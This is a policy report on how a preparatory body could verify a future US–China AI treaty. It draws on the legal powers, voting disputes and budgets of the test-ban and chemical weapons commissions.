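Some of these routes could be combined. National institutes could lend an interim body its first evaluators, for example, and the United States and China could use it to run joint experiments. The disagreements that remain are about these questions:

- Can evaluators rely on goodwill for access, or do they need a legal promise? If they need one, would any government give it before a treaty binds it?
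- Should the United States and China start alone and move faster, or should other states have a say from the beginning, since they would eventually have to accept limits too?
- How much has to work on the treaty's first day, and would states give inspectors enough access to make up for missing technology?
- Can anyone design useful checks before governments have decided what to limit, and would those checks still work several years later?
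- Would an international staff keep secrets as well as two governments that dealt only with each other?
- Who would pay for the work, and keep it going, when relations between the main members were bad?
- Would an interim body bring an agreement closer, or would it let governments appear to be making progress while they put off a decision?

Past commissions offer evidence on most of these, but much less on whether the US or China will ever want to limit its own AI development. A government that does not want a limit has little reason to help build a way to verify one.

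## What legal standing and powers signatories can give an interim body

States that sign a treaty can make its preparatory commission a separate legal entity years before the treaty takes effect. The commission can then rent offices, hire staff, buy equipment and make agreements with governments. But neither the chemical weapons commission nor the test-ban commission could enter a site or demand information without the consent of the state concerned.

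### The test-ban resolution

The signatories of the CTBT met in New York on 19 November 1996 and adopted the *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (CTBTO, 1996). In paragraph 1 they gave the commission two purposes, both of which assume a finished treaty: to make the preparations needed for the treaty to work, and to prepare the first conference of its parties.

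Under paragraph 7, the commission has "standing as an international organization, authority to negotiate and enter into agreements", and any other legal capacity it needs. Legal capacity lets the commission own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Without it, a member government might have to rent the offices and employ the staff, and the commission would depend on that government's goodwill.

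The commission has used this authority widely. The United Nations' *Treaty Series* (2019) includes ten agreements, registered with the UN in March 2013, between the commission and individual states, including France, Argentina and Russia. The UN says that registration does not give a party any status it would otherwise lack, so the register is evidence of practice but does not settle the commission's legal status.

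Paragraphs 13 to 15 cover the technical work. The commission has to get the verification system ready for the day the treaty enters into force, and report to the first conference on whether it is ready. It develops and tests the monitoring network and the data centre, and may also run them provisionally, which lets stations send real data before the treaty is in force. For on-site inspections, the commission writes a manual and an equipment list, plans the training of inspectors, and buys and tests equipment, but the signatories did not authorise it to carry out inspections.

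Much of what the commission writes, including the manuals and the equipment list, is only a draft until the first conference approves it. This makes it easier for cautious governments to take part. American and Chinese engineers could jointly write a manual for data-centre inspections without committing either country to admit an inspector.

Paragraph 22 requires the host country to give the commission, its staff and the delegates the privileges and immunities they need to work independently.

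### Three legal bases

Signatories can set up a preparatory commission without adopting a separate resolution. The IAEA's founders established theirs in an annex to the treaty, and the UN General Assembly created the one for the high seas agreement.

| Legal basis | Legal capacity | Speed | Dependence on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution of the signatories (CWC, CTBT) | Stated in the resolution | CWC: the day the treaty opened for signature. CTBT: 56 days after | High. The commission needs its own agreement on offices, taxes and immunity |
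| Annex to the treaty (IAEA) | Not stated for the commission | The day the treaty opened for signature | The commission chose where to meet, but had no stated immunity there |
| General Assembly resolution (high seas) | None of its own | 217 days after the treaty opened for signature | Low, but it depends on the UN for staff and premises |

The CWC's signatories could act on the first day because they adopted their resolution at the signing ceremony in Paris. Paragraph 7 of the *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, is narrower than the CTBT's. It grants only "such legal capacity as necessary" for the commission's work and does not mention international organisations or agreements. The commission still concluded a headquarters agreement with the Netherlands, according to OPCW's *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission*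 (1997). The CTBT's longer wording is safer for a body that must make agreements with dozens of states, since it leaves less for their lawyers to dispute.

The main text of the IAEA Statute could not take effect until enough states had ratified it, but the annex creating the preparatory commission took effect on the first day the Statute was open for signature, so no second meeting was needed to set up the commission. However, the article that gives the agency legal capacity and immunities in every member's territory was in the main text, so the commission could not rely on it until the main text took effect. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by including the CTBT's paragraph 7 in an annex that takes effect immediately. Negotiators would then have to agree on the interim body's design along with the rest of the treaty, which might delay signature.

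The high seas commission is in effect a series of UN meetings. Singapore's draft resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2024), provided for meetings at UN headquarters and asked the Secretary-General to supply a secretariat. UN staff working on the high seas agreement already have the UN's immunities in the many states that accept them. The commission's members have limited independence, though. IISD's *BBNJ Agreement PrepCom Agrees Meeting Dates, Programme of Work* reported that they agreed on dates for their 2025 sessions subject to the General Assembly's approval. This arrangement may be tolerable for a body that drafts rules of procedure, but it would be a poor one for a body that had to buy test equipment and keep company secrets.

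A resolution of the signatories is the best way to set up an interim AI verification body. A small group of states can adopt one without waiting for a UN majority, and they can use it to give the body whatever legal capacity its work requires.

### Agreements with host countries

A commission's founding text leaves the details of its immunity to an agreement with the host country. The CTBT commission and Austria signed such an agreement on 18 March 1997 and later made another on social security, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Agreement Between the Republic of Austria and the Preparatory Commission*.

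The Dutch offer to the chemical weapons commission, annexed to the Paris resolution, shows what such agreements contain. Nobody could sue an ordinary staff member over official acts, inspect official baggage or seize official papers, but a staff member who caused a car accident could still face a claim for damages. The Netherlands also offered a 3,300-square-metre office free for up to five years, access to a laboratory's database of chemical measurements, and free training for 100 to 150 candidate inspectors, mainly from developing countries. This help saved the commission a lot of time but made it dependent on one government. The commission set up a committee to deal with the host and, for security reasons, rejected the first site offered for the permanent headquarters.

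Host-country immunity applies only in the host country, because a treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted them. If an inspector based in Vienna visited a data centre in a third country and a court there ordered her to hand over her laptop, she would need a promise of protection from that country, because Austria's promise to protect her papers would not apply there.

The CTBT commission obtains such promises through facility agreements with the states that host its stations. Its standard text is the *Draft Agreement/Arrangement Between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (2022), under which the host applies the UN's convention on privileges and immunities to the commission's officials and experts, exempts their equipment from customs duties, and transmits the station's data to Vienna. The host also keeps considerable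 control, since the two sides consult at least 14 days before a team arrives, and the host may refuse particular team members and inspect what they bring.

All 89 host states are supposed to conclude one of these agreements. The CTBTO's *Facility Agreements* lists 42 in force in 2026 and nine more signed but not in force. Neither the United States nor China has signed one. Yet the lack of an agreement has not stopped most of the work. The 42 states host about 185 facilities, or 55 per cent of the network, so at least about 120 of the 307 facilities that the commission has certified must be in states without an agreement in force. Governments that want the system to work will often cooperate informally. The agreements matter more when a government no longer wants it to work, though even then they may not be enough.

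### The stations that went silent in 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Many outside analysts suspected it involved a nuclear-powered missile. Russia hosts 32 of the test-ban network's facilities, according to the CTBTO, including eight radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive material. Two of these, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data on 10 August, and stations at Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August.

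Lassina Zerbo, then the commission's executive secretary, said the station operators had reported communication and network problems. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, instead said that the accident had nothing to do with the commission, whose job was to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and that sending data from national stations was voluntary for every country. By 20 August, Zerbo had reported that some Russian stations were working again and sending the missing data.

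Ryabkov was right that the CTBT itself could not oblige Russia to send anything, since it was not in force. But Russia also had a facility agreement. Interfax's *Putin signs law on ratification of IMS facilities agreement* (2006) reported that the Russian parliament approved it in late 2006. Under the commission's model text, a host "shall transmit data" and must notify the commission of any problem and estimate how long the repair will take. If Russia accepted the same terms, the agreement obliged it to send data.

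Whether it did is less clear. The model places these duties among "post-certification activities", a phrase that appears in the titles of the French and Philippine agreements but not Russia's. A title is weak evidence either way, though, and Interfax described the Russian agreement as covering the temporary operation of the stations.

The commission would have had little recourse even if the duty was clear. When a dispute arises under the model agreement, the parties consult each other, and if that fails, either may ask the commission for "its advice and assistance". The commission is itself one of the parties, and the agreement does not provide for a court or arbitrator.

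A similar gap would do more damage to AI verification. Stations abroad could still have detected a Russian nuclear test, but if a government switched off a data centre's cameras and chip monitors for ten days, there might be no other source for the missing information. An interim body could not prevent this, but its founding resolution could at least require it to promptly tell all members that data had stopped and what reason the host had given.

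### No inspections and no verdicts

Once the CTBT is in force, a state that suspects another of a nuclear test will be able to demand an explanation within 48 hours. It can also request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) describes these procedures and stresses that member states, not the technical staff, will judge whether anyone has broken the treaty. Until the treaty is in force, there is no Executive Council to approve an inspection. The commission can tell signatories what its instruments recorded, but it cannot rule that one of them carried out a forbidden test.

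Chalmers and Wingo suggest that nuclear-armed signatories could reassure each other in the meantime by voluntarily declaring their test sites and inviting visits. The same approach would be useful for AI. A government could invite the interim body to count the chips in one data centre, which would give inspectors practice without creating a right to inspect others.

### The duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose

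Signing a treaty creates one general obligation. Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the rules for treaties between states, requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the signed treaty's object and purpose. The duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to ratify. If the state does ratify, the duty continues until the treaty enters into force, provided that this is not unduly delayed. China is a party to the Vienna Convention. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though it regards many of the rules as binding customary law.

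Article 18 prohibits only the most destructive acts and does not require a signatory to carry out the treaty early. A nuclear explosion by a CTBT signatory would probably violate it. Turning off a radionuclide station for a week or two probably would not, because the state can turn it back on and the treaty can still work. A signatory can also release itself from this obligation easily, as the United States did for the statute of the International Criminal Court in 2002 with a short letter to the UN Secretary-General. Russia revoked its ratification of the CTBT but remains bound as a signatory.

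Hiding 50,000 chips before inspectors' first count would arguably defeat the purpose of an AI treaty's chip register. It would be harder to condemn a developer for racing to finish a huge training run before the treaty took effect. The developer could argue that the treaty limited only future runs, even though the model would still exist afterwards, and no interim body would have the authority to settle the dispute.

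Drafters who want restraint before entry into force should therefore state it explicitly. One method is provisional application, by which states agree to follow some or all of a treaty while they complete their domestic procedures. Russia and the CTBT commission provisionally applied their facility agreement from the day they signed it, 22 March 2005, according to the CTBTO's *Russian Federation signs Facility Agreement*, and it entered into force 21 months later. Signatories of an AI treaty could apply the duty to declare chips in the same way. Any signatory could still withdraw from the arrangement, but would have to do so openly.

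### Wording for an AI body

Much of the CTBT resolution would work for AI with small changes.

| CTBT paragraph | What an AI resolution could copy | What it would need to add or change |
|---|---|---|
| 1: purpose | Preparing the treaty's implementation and first conference | If there is no finished treaty, the verification methods to develop |
| 7: standing | All of it | Explicit power to make agreements with companies |
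| 12: draft agreements | Model agreements with states | Model agreements with data-centre owners |
| 13: readiness | A report to the first conference | Which checks must work on the first day |
| 14: monitoring | Development, testing and provisional operation | AI methods in place of seismic and other sensors, and notice of gaps in the data |
| 15: inspections | A manual, an equipment list, training and tests | Practice visits to working data centres |
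| 22: immunity | The host country's duties | The same protection in every member state that staff visit |

The change to paragraph 1 may matter most. Signatories can adopt a resolution like the CTBT's only if they have a treaty to sign. If the United States and China wanted to start before they had agreed on limits, they would need a short, standalone founding agreement.

The model facility agreement would need more rewriting than the resolution. Under the model, the host government owns any equipment that the CTBT commission permanently installs at a station, starting when the equipment enters its jurisdiction. That is reasonable for a seismometer but would be risky for a sealed device that monitors AI chips, because the government with the most reason to tamper with the device would own it. The host also inspects incoming equipment without the commission's team leader, unless the leader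 decides to attend. Two rivals who both have to trust a device would probably each want their own experts at the inspection.

The wording for company-owned data centres is the hardest to draft. The CTBT's signatories listed states and international organisations as partners in paragraph 12, and under the model agreement a host government promises only "all reasonable efforts" to make local entities cooperate. Signing a resolution does not necessarily allow a government to open a private building to foreign inspectors, so it needs either a national law or the owner's consent.

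The US Congress passed a law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, a year after the convention entered into force. The law lets the government seek a search warrant when a company refuses an inspection. A legislature is unlikely to grant such powers to an interim body whose treaty it has not yet approved, so the body would have to rely at first on companies' consent.

A company could consent to inspections in a contract that specifies which rooms inspectors may enter, what they may measure and who pays if they damage a chip. But the owner of a data centre often rents its chips to other companies, and may have promised them that nobody will look at their work. Inspectors could count the chips with the owner's permission alone, but they might also need permission from every customer to find out what the chips were computing.

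A company with something to hide could refuse inspection. That would defeat the purpose of a treaty's inspectorate, but it is a smaller problem for an interim body, which needs only enough willing companies to test whether its methods work.

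## Who belongs, who votes and who can block

Every state that signs the test-ban treaty gets one seat and one vote in its preparatory commission. Under the CTBTO resolution of 1996, members should take all decisions by consensus, which in practice means that nobody objects. If a matter still comes up for a vote, the chairman must defer it for 24 hours and seek a compromise during that time. After that, a simple majority of the members present and voting decides procedural questions, and a two-thirds majority decides substantive ones. If members disagree about which kind a question is, it counts as substantive unless two thirds of them decide otherwise, so a bare majority can't avoid the higher threshold by calling a question procedural.

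If all 188 members voted, a substantive decision would need 126 votes to reach two thirds, so 63 members could block it. Neither the United States nor China has the veto it holds in the UN Security Council, so they would need 61 allies to stop a proposal they both opposed.

Even without a veto, the United States and China can do a lot of damage by withholding money, data or access. When the chemical weapons commission divided up its first three-month budget, the United States owed $453,023, about a quarter of the total, and dozens of states owed $181 each, though every state had one vote, according to OPCW's *Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1993). A host state can also stop sending data, as Russia showed in 2019, or refuse to let the commission's staff in. Two thirds of the members can adopt an inspection procedure, but they can't make either country use it. This helps explain why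 the members prefer consensus even though the rules allow a vote after a day.

### What consensus left undone in The Hague

The chemical weapons commission, which had 162 member states by April 1997, took every decision by consensus, according to OPCW's final report of that month. The issues its members could not agree on fill 63 numbered paragraphs (63 to 125), and many concern the central parts of the inspection system.

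| Subject | Settled | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Requirements for many instruments; how a host may examine them on arrival | The list of approved equipment; which items inspectors may use in which type of inspection |
| Challenge inspections, which one state demands at another's site | Standard forms; signs that a request is an abuse | Detailed procedures; the timing of notice; costs if a state abuses the right |
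| Declarations | Rounding national totals to the nearest tonne; naming every storage site | What exactly counts as a chemical weapon; several declaration requirements |
| Weapons sites | Inspection guidelines for destruction plants; how often to visit stores | Guidelines for production plants; model agreements for production, storage and destruction sites |
| Administration | Financial regulations; headquarters agreement; transfer of property | Staff regulations and rules; the 1997 budget; how to share out some council seats |

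The members generally agreed on how to measure something before they agreed on when an inspector could measure it. They set detailed requirements for sampling kits and protective gear, and the secretariat bought about 15,000 items. But they could not agree on which of these an inspector could bring to a particular type of inspection, since every instrument allowed on site might reveal something the host wanted to hide. They also set standards for the laboratories that would analyse samples, but did not settle how to keep the samples secure in transit.

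Some results do not fit this pattern. The commission adopted a policy on confidentiality, a very sensitive subject, although it left some legal questions open. It did not settle the staff regulations, which seem routine but determine who gets hired and on what terms. The members also never agreed on how to treat facilities that process castor beans, which contain the poison ricin.

They did find ways to reach consensus faster. For example, they approved the draft headquarters agreement provisionally, and the approval became final because no delegation objected by 10 January 1997. Under this method, often called a silence procedure, a government must actively object to block a decision. The verification working group also "noted" many technical specifications without formally adopting them, which let the secretariat continue its work without any government having to endorse them.

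The commission passed its unfinished business to the first conference of the treaty's parties, along with a list of non-binding working papers, and recommended that the conference settle the issues early. The conference opened on 6 May 1997, a week after the treaty took effect. States that had ratified by then owed their first declarations on 29 May, so the new organisation, the OPCW, had just over three weeks to settle what they had to declare. The commission suggested that, for the time being, the conference could adopt the equipment requirements already agreed while it continued to argue about the approved list. Other disputes lasted much longer. OPCW members did not agree until 2009 on how dilute a mixture of certain toxic chemicals had to be for companies not to have to declare it.

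A vote would have given the commission a text on challenge inspections, but the states that lost would still have had to ratify the treaty and admit the inspectors. Voting would probably have helped more with the staff regulations or the budget, because a government that loses on those does not have to let inspectors into its buildings. An AI body's founding resolution could set separate voting rules for inspections and for administrative matters.

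### The election that took two attempts

The test-ban commission has used its two-thirds rule in a serious dispute, but the dispute was over who should run the secretariat, not how to verify anything. Lassina Zerbo, the executive secretary, was due to finish his second four-year term in July 2021 and was available for a third. No rule prevented this, but the United States and many other members thought two terms should be the limit. Australia nominated Robert Floyd, the head of its nuclear safeguards office.

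The first dispute in the CTBTO preparatory commission's leadership election was over who could vote. A member loses its vote if it has not paid in full within 365 days of receiving the bill, unless the commission decides that the reasons are beyond the member's control. In July 2020, during the pandemic, 73 members had not fully paid, according to Arms Control Today's *CTBTO Begins Leadership Selection Process*. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, and China argued that the election would be legitimate only if every signatory could take part. Other governments, mostly Western, replied that letting members vote without having paid would set a bad precedent.

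After months of talks the members gave up on consensus and voted in October on three proposals. Kimball (2020), in *CTBTO Clears Path for Leadership Decision*, gives the results:

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Group: restore the vote to all 29 applicants | 35 | 42 | 12 | 52 |
| Russia: restore it to 15, including Iran | 43 | 42 | 14 | 57 |
| Canada: restore it to nine | 52 | 20 | 16 | 48 |

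The last column is two thirds of the votes for and against, rounded up, because abstentions do not count. Canada's proposal passed with 52 votes in a commission that then had 184 members. PassBlue's *Bickering at the Nuclear Test-Ban Organization Reflects Global Hardening* (2020) described this as the first controversial decision by a two-thirds majority in the commission's 24 years, and put the number of applicants at 25. Western states were divided over Russia's list. The United States strongly opposed it, apparently because of Iran, but France and Germany voted for it. Russia's ambassador called the outcome "politically motivated" but thought it was time to move on.

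In December Floyd won 91 votes to 46, with three abstentions. He needed two thirds of the 137 votes for and against, which meant 92, so he fell one vote short. Zerbo did not win even a simple majority, and the commission had to reopen nominations. *States Fail to Agree on CTBTO Leader* (Kimball, 2021) cites diplomats who said that resentment over the October dispute had affected the result.

The members were more careful the second time, agreeing by consensus in March 2021 that everyone who had voted in December could vote again, along with new signatories and members who had since paid. InDepthNews expected about 150 eligible voters. On 20 May, Floyd won in the fifth round by 96 to 48 with two abstentions, according to The New Daily's *Australian, Dr Robert Floyd, elected to lead nuclear test-ban body* (2021). That was exactly the two thirds he needed. If either abstaining state had voted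 against him, he would have lost again, with about ten weeks of Zerbo's term left. New Era's *Floyd reappointed as CTBTO executive secretary* reports that the members have since given him a second term, which runs through 2029.

The two-thirds rule eventually produced a leader whom a third of the voters had opposed, and the commission kept working. But the rule for members in arrears made things worse, because just before a close election, the members who could vote had to decide which of those in arrears could vote too. An AI body could let its auditor decide hardship cases, or decide them on a fixed date each year, before anyone knows what the next important vote will be.

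The chemical weapons commission avoided such a fight by sharing out the main posts in its first week. The chairmanship rotated every six months, and each of the five regional groups had a vice-chairman. The members appointed Ian Kenyon, from Britain, as executive secretary on the understanding that the first head of the permanent organisation would come from a developing country. Kenyon's contract ran for two years and then renewed automatically for a year at a time unless the commission decided otherwise, so a failed vote would not have left the post empty.

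### Members that have not ratified, and states that never signed

The United States, China and Russia belong to the test-ban commission, although none has a current ratification of the treaty. In late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume nuclear testing, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026), yet each still has a vote on the system that would detect such tests.

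The drawback is that a government can delay the treaty by not ratifying it and meanwhile argue that the verification system should stay modest because the treaty is not in force. Mayhew and Höfter report that some signatories say the monitoring stations are only provisional and should not be fully maintained yet, while others answer that neglect will cost more later. Mayhew and Höfter do not name the states on either side, so the argument against full maintenance may not come mainly from states that have failed to ratify.

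Limiting membership to states that had ratified would have been worse. The commission would never have included the United States or China, and it would have lost Russia in 2023. It would also have had fewer monitoring stations. China has still not ratified, but the commission brought important stations there into operation during Zerbo's time in office, according to *States Finally Settle on Next Leader for CTBTO* (Kimball, 2021).

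India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed the treaty, so they have no vote, and the commission cannot hire their citizens. They are also the only states known to have tested nuclear weapons since the treaty opened for signature. The commission can still do its job without them, because seismic stations in other countries can detect a North Korean test.

A missing state would do much more harm to an AI body, which could not count on detection from abroad. Another risk is that, because signing is easy, a government could join to learn how inspectors look for undeclared chips and then never ratify. Knowing which data centres inspectors will check, and how, would help a state hide a training run far more than knowing how a seismometer works helps it hide a large explosion. Drafters could let every signatory vote on the budget and the general plan, but share details of detection methods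 only with states that had opened a site of their own for trials.

### Three ways to share out votes on AI

**Equal votes** would be the simplest choice and the easiest to defend to smaller states. Suppose 30 states joined and used the test-ban rule. Twenty votes would pass a substantive decision if everyone voted, and the United States and China would need nine allies to block one. But 20 states with few AI chips could then write the inspection rules for data centres that are mostly in two countries. Those two would either stay out or insist on consensus for everything important, which would give all 30 members a veto.

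**Votes weighted by computing capacity** would bring power in the body closer to power in the industry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States had 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 20 per cent and all other states the remaining 20. Under a two-thirds rule, the United States could block any decision alone. China could not block one alone, or pass one even with the support of every state except the United States. The United States could also reduce China's share of the vote by tightening its restrictions on chip exports. It is hard to see why China would accept that. The body would also need a reliable count of every state's chips before its first vote, but learning how to produce that count would be part of its purpose.

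**A small council with a technical board** is closer to the coalition that Scher and colleagues propose, in which neither the United States nor China could outvote the other while they were the only two members. Under a two-thirds rule, any two of three members could outvote the third, so both governments would probably demand an explicit veto before letting others in. The council would set the budget and the overall programme, and a board of engineers and inspectors below it would choose instruments and run trials.

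The chemical weapons record gives good reason to doubt that such a board could stay technical. Engineers can judge whether a chip monitor works, but governments would want to decide for themselves whether an inspector may connect it to a working data centre, because that could expose secrets. The members in The Hague had plenty of experts and still could not finish the equipment list. Under a silence procedure, the board's choice could take effect for trials after, say, 30 days unless a council member objected. This would help a little, because governments would have to object openly to block a choice.

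States outside the council might also refuse to carry out its decisions. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that goes with them. A chip register would depend on both governments, so leaving them off the council would be a mistake.

Of the three options, a version of equal votes with a small membership seems best for an interim body. Vetoes matter most in an organisation that can order inspections, and an interim body could only go where it was invited. If the United States lost a vote on how to count chips, it could still keep the body's staff out of its own data centres. The founding resolution could make this right of refusal explicit and let two thirds of the members decide on staff, purchases and trials at sites whose hosts had agreed to them.

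This may not reassure governments enough. Drafts usually become the starting point for the permanent rules, and a state that lost a vote on the draft manual might struggle to reopen the question later. The resolution creating the AI body could require any outvoted member's objections to be recorded next to the text, so that the conference of parties would see both before approving the manual.

### Where companies fit

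No company had a vote in either commission, but the chemical industry could still make its views known. The secretariat in The Hague had a branch for industry relations, a group of government experts dealt with industry questions, and the commission invited chemical industry associations to apply to attend the first conference of parties.

AI companies would have a better claim to a formal role than chemical companies did, because they own most of the data centres and employ many of the people who understand them. But giving them votes would be a bad idea, because they would be voting on how inspectors examined their own buildings, and the United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, would in effect gain extra votes.

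Observer status would avoid this, but observers do not have to help. If companies could only comment on a finished draft, governments might approve a procedure that shut down a data centre for a week or damaged its equipment, and not find out until the first trial.

It would be better to let company engineers join the working groups that write and test procedures, but not vote in the plenary. This could also ease a problem with membership by signature. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China considers it part of its own territory and would not accept it as a signatory. Engineers from a Taiwanese chipmaker could perhaps contribute as technical experts even though Taiwanese officials could not sit as delegates.

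A company could steer the work towards its own products. If inspectors came to rely on a security feature that only one manufacturer's chips had, that manufacturer would gain a very large market. Engineers should therefore have to declare their employer and what they would gain from a proposal. People with no stake in the result should run the trials that decide between competing designs.

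## Who pays, and what happens when members do not

A state that signs the test-ban treaty has to help pay for the treaty's preparatory commission, even if it never ratifies. Under paragraph 5 of the CTBTO resolution, all signatories share the costs each year through mandatory payments called assessed contributions. The shares follow the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget, which depends mainly on the size of a country's economy. The commission adjusts them because some UN members have not signed the treaty. For example, if the signatories' UN shares added up to 80 per cent, a state with a UN share of 4 per cent would pay 4 ÷ 0.8, or 5 per cent, of the commission's budget.

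Members can also make voluntary contributions, in money or in kind. These do not reduce what they owe, although the resolution leaves open the possibility of crediting states for some of the equipment they provide.

The only penalty for a government that does not pay is losing its vote after 365 days. It could pay every bill eleven months late and keep its vote, even though the commission has to pay salaries in January.

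### Two budgets in The Hague

The chemical weapons commission had money almost immediately. Herby (1993), in *International Organization for Chemical Disarmament Established in the Hague*, reported that the commission adopted a budget of $1.8 million for its first three months and noted contributions of about $2 million from twelve states, including the United States. Deciding when to pay for inspectors was harder. The signatories expected the treaty to take effect in early 1995, but that depended on 65 states ratifying it. Hiring a full inspectorate too early would mean paying people who had nothing to inspect, but waiting until the treaty took effect would mean that no inspectors were ready.

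They solved this by dividing the budget in two. Part I covered the secretariat's continuing work and ran from the start. Part II covered what the new organisation would need as soon as the treaty was in force. The commission could not spend Part II until a "trigger point", which was 16 July 1994 or the day of the 65th ratification, whichever came later. Everyone would then know that they had 180 days before the treaty entered into force. The commission reviewed Part II every year so that an up-to-date version was ready.

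The 65th ratification came on 31 October 1996. It released 30.4 million guilders and 106 more staff posts. That was more money for six months than Part I had provided for the whole of 1996. The OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Final Report* (1997) gives the budgets and what members still owed on 15 April 1997, two weeks before the treaty took effect:

| Budget | Million guilders | Members in arrears | Amount owed | Share unpaid |
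|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993, Part I | 15.7 | 51 | $0.2 million | Under 3% |
| 1994, Part I | 34.4 | 68 | 1.05 million guilders | 3% |
| 1995, Part I | 27.3 | 77 | 0.84 million guilders | 3% |
| 1996, Part I | 24.9 | 85 | 1.07 million guilders | 4% |
| 1996, Part II | 30.4 | 97 | 11.25 million guilders | 37% |
| 1997, Part I | 13.2 | 116 | 4.19 million guilders | 32% |

The Part I budgets totalled 115.5 million guilders. The trigger probably saved a similar amount. If the commission had started Part II in July 1994 and spent 30.4 million guilders every 180 days until the 65th ratification, 838 days later, it would have spent about 140 million more. The real saving would have been smaller, because the commission would not have bought the same equipment every six months.

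The design's weakness was that not all the money arrived. More than a third of Part II was still unpaid when the commission had almost finished spending that part of the budget.

Most of the shortfall looks like normal lateness rather than a result of short notice. Governments usually plan their budgets at least a year ahead, and none could have known that this bill would come in late 1996. But members were nearly as far behind on Part I for 1997, an ordinary annual budget that they could have expected. Both bills were less than six months old, and members had paid nearly all of the older ones. Late payment does more harm when a body has only 180 days to spend the money.

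Poverty explains why many members were in arrears, but it accounts for little of the money owed. The 51 members that still owed money for 1993 owed only about $200,000 in total. Of the two 1996 budgets, 85 members were in arrears for Part I and 97 for Part II, but the total owed for Part II was more than ten times as large. At least one large contributor must have been late. The United States, which had been assessed about a quarter of the first budget, could have accounted for most of the difference on its own, but the commission's table does not list the debtors by name.

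Some governments may also have disliked paying for inspectors under a treaty they had not ratified. This was probably not the main reason, since the 1997 figures show that members were late paying the secretariat's routine costs too.

An interim AI verification body could copy the trigger but collect some of the money beforehand, by having members pay each year into a reserve that it could not use until the trigger occurred. Finance ministries would dislike leaving money unused, but a reserve of even a third of Part II would have covered most of the gap in The Hague.

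### Thirty years of test-ban budgets

The test-ban commission could not wait for a trigger in the same way, because its monitoring network would take many years to build. Its budgets from 1997 to 2025 totalled about $3.15 billion, according to CTBTO (2025). For 2026 its members approved $80.6 million and €58.7 million. The commission budgets in two currencies to limit its losses when exchange rates move. At its budget rate of one dollar to the euro, the total is $139.3 million, the same as in 2025, which diplomats call zero nominal growth. If prices rise by 3 per cent, this amounts to a cut of about $4 million in real terms.

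Collecting contributions has become harder. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that by the end of 2025 members had paid about 84 per cent of that year's contributions and still owed about $22 million at the budget exchange rate. A year earlier, they had paid about 95 per cent of the dollar portion and 93 per cent of the euro portion.

CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025) lists 104 states that had paid in full by 31 December, and the United States is not among them. It must have paid, or received credit for, at least a quarter of its bill, because its share is about 22 per cent of the total and only about 16 per cent of the total was missing. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) shows that by 23 August 2026, 95 states had paid that year's contribution in full and 27, including China and Russia, had paid part of it, but the United States was in neither group.

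This also happened in 2001, when the George W. Bush administration, which opposed ratifying the treaty, decided to keep paying for the monitoring network but not for work on on-site inspections. The United States could already use the network's data, but not the inspections. The Washington Times (2007) reported that by May 2007 the United States owed $38 million and had lost its vote. Officials in Vienna warned that they could not complete the network without the money and worried that other countries might start withholding theirs.

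The US Congress restricted funding for the commission in the defence act for 2018. In June 2026 a member of the House of Representatives proposed repealing the restriction (Foster (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

Losing its vote seems to give a large contributor little reason to pay, since the commission seldom votes. The United Nations has a similar penalty that takes longer to apply, and the United States has withheld some of its UN dues at times since 1980. In *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, casquebleu thinks the United States could lose its UN vote in 2027 and doubts that it would make the large payments required to keep it. Smaller states have more reason to care about their vote, as the dispute before the test-ban commission's 2020 election showed.

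In August 2026 the G-77 and China (2026) told Working Group B, which handles verification, that the commission was in a "liquidity crisis", meaning it was short of cash even though its members had approved a budget. The EU (2026) urged all signatories to pay what they owed and said it was concerned about zero nominal growth in the budget. In May the EU had asked the secretariat for contingency plans in case contributions remained unpaid, and had warned of growing "technical debt" (deferred repairs and replacements) in the network. Members had still not agreed on an updated budget for 2027 when the EU spoke at the June plenary.

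The shortage also made members' disagreements about priorities matter more. The EU wanted the monitoring network to remain the top priority and referred to "potential savings" when discussing the future of on-site inspection. The G-77 and China wanted money and time balanced between the network, the data centre and inspections. They also repeated that the network was only "provisional and testing in nature", a phrase that supports the signatories who do not want to maintain it fully yet.

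The commission cannot automatically keep a surplus to cover later shortfalls. It ended 2022–2023 with a cash surplus of $26.1 million, but could keep only the $12.4 million that members agreed to give up. About $9.9 million of that went to sustaining the network. The United Nations also has to return unspent money, and Deseret News (2026) names this rule and unpaid dues as causes of the UN's financial crisis. Money that arrives too late to spend can look like a surplus, even if the body cancelled work for lack of cash. The founding resolution of an AI body should let it keep at least some of its surplus as a reserve.

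### What the UN scale would mean for AI

Suppose an AI body had the test-ban commission's budget of $139.3 million and nearly every state joined. The United States pays about 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, according to Turkmenportal's *The UN is facing a liquidity crisis due to delayed contributions* (2026), and China's share is about 20 per cent. They would owe:

- United States: 0.22 × $139.3 million = $30.6 million.
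- China: 0.20 × $139.3 million = $27.9 million.
- All other members: $80.8 million.

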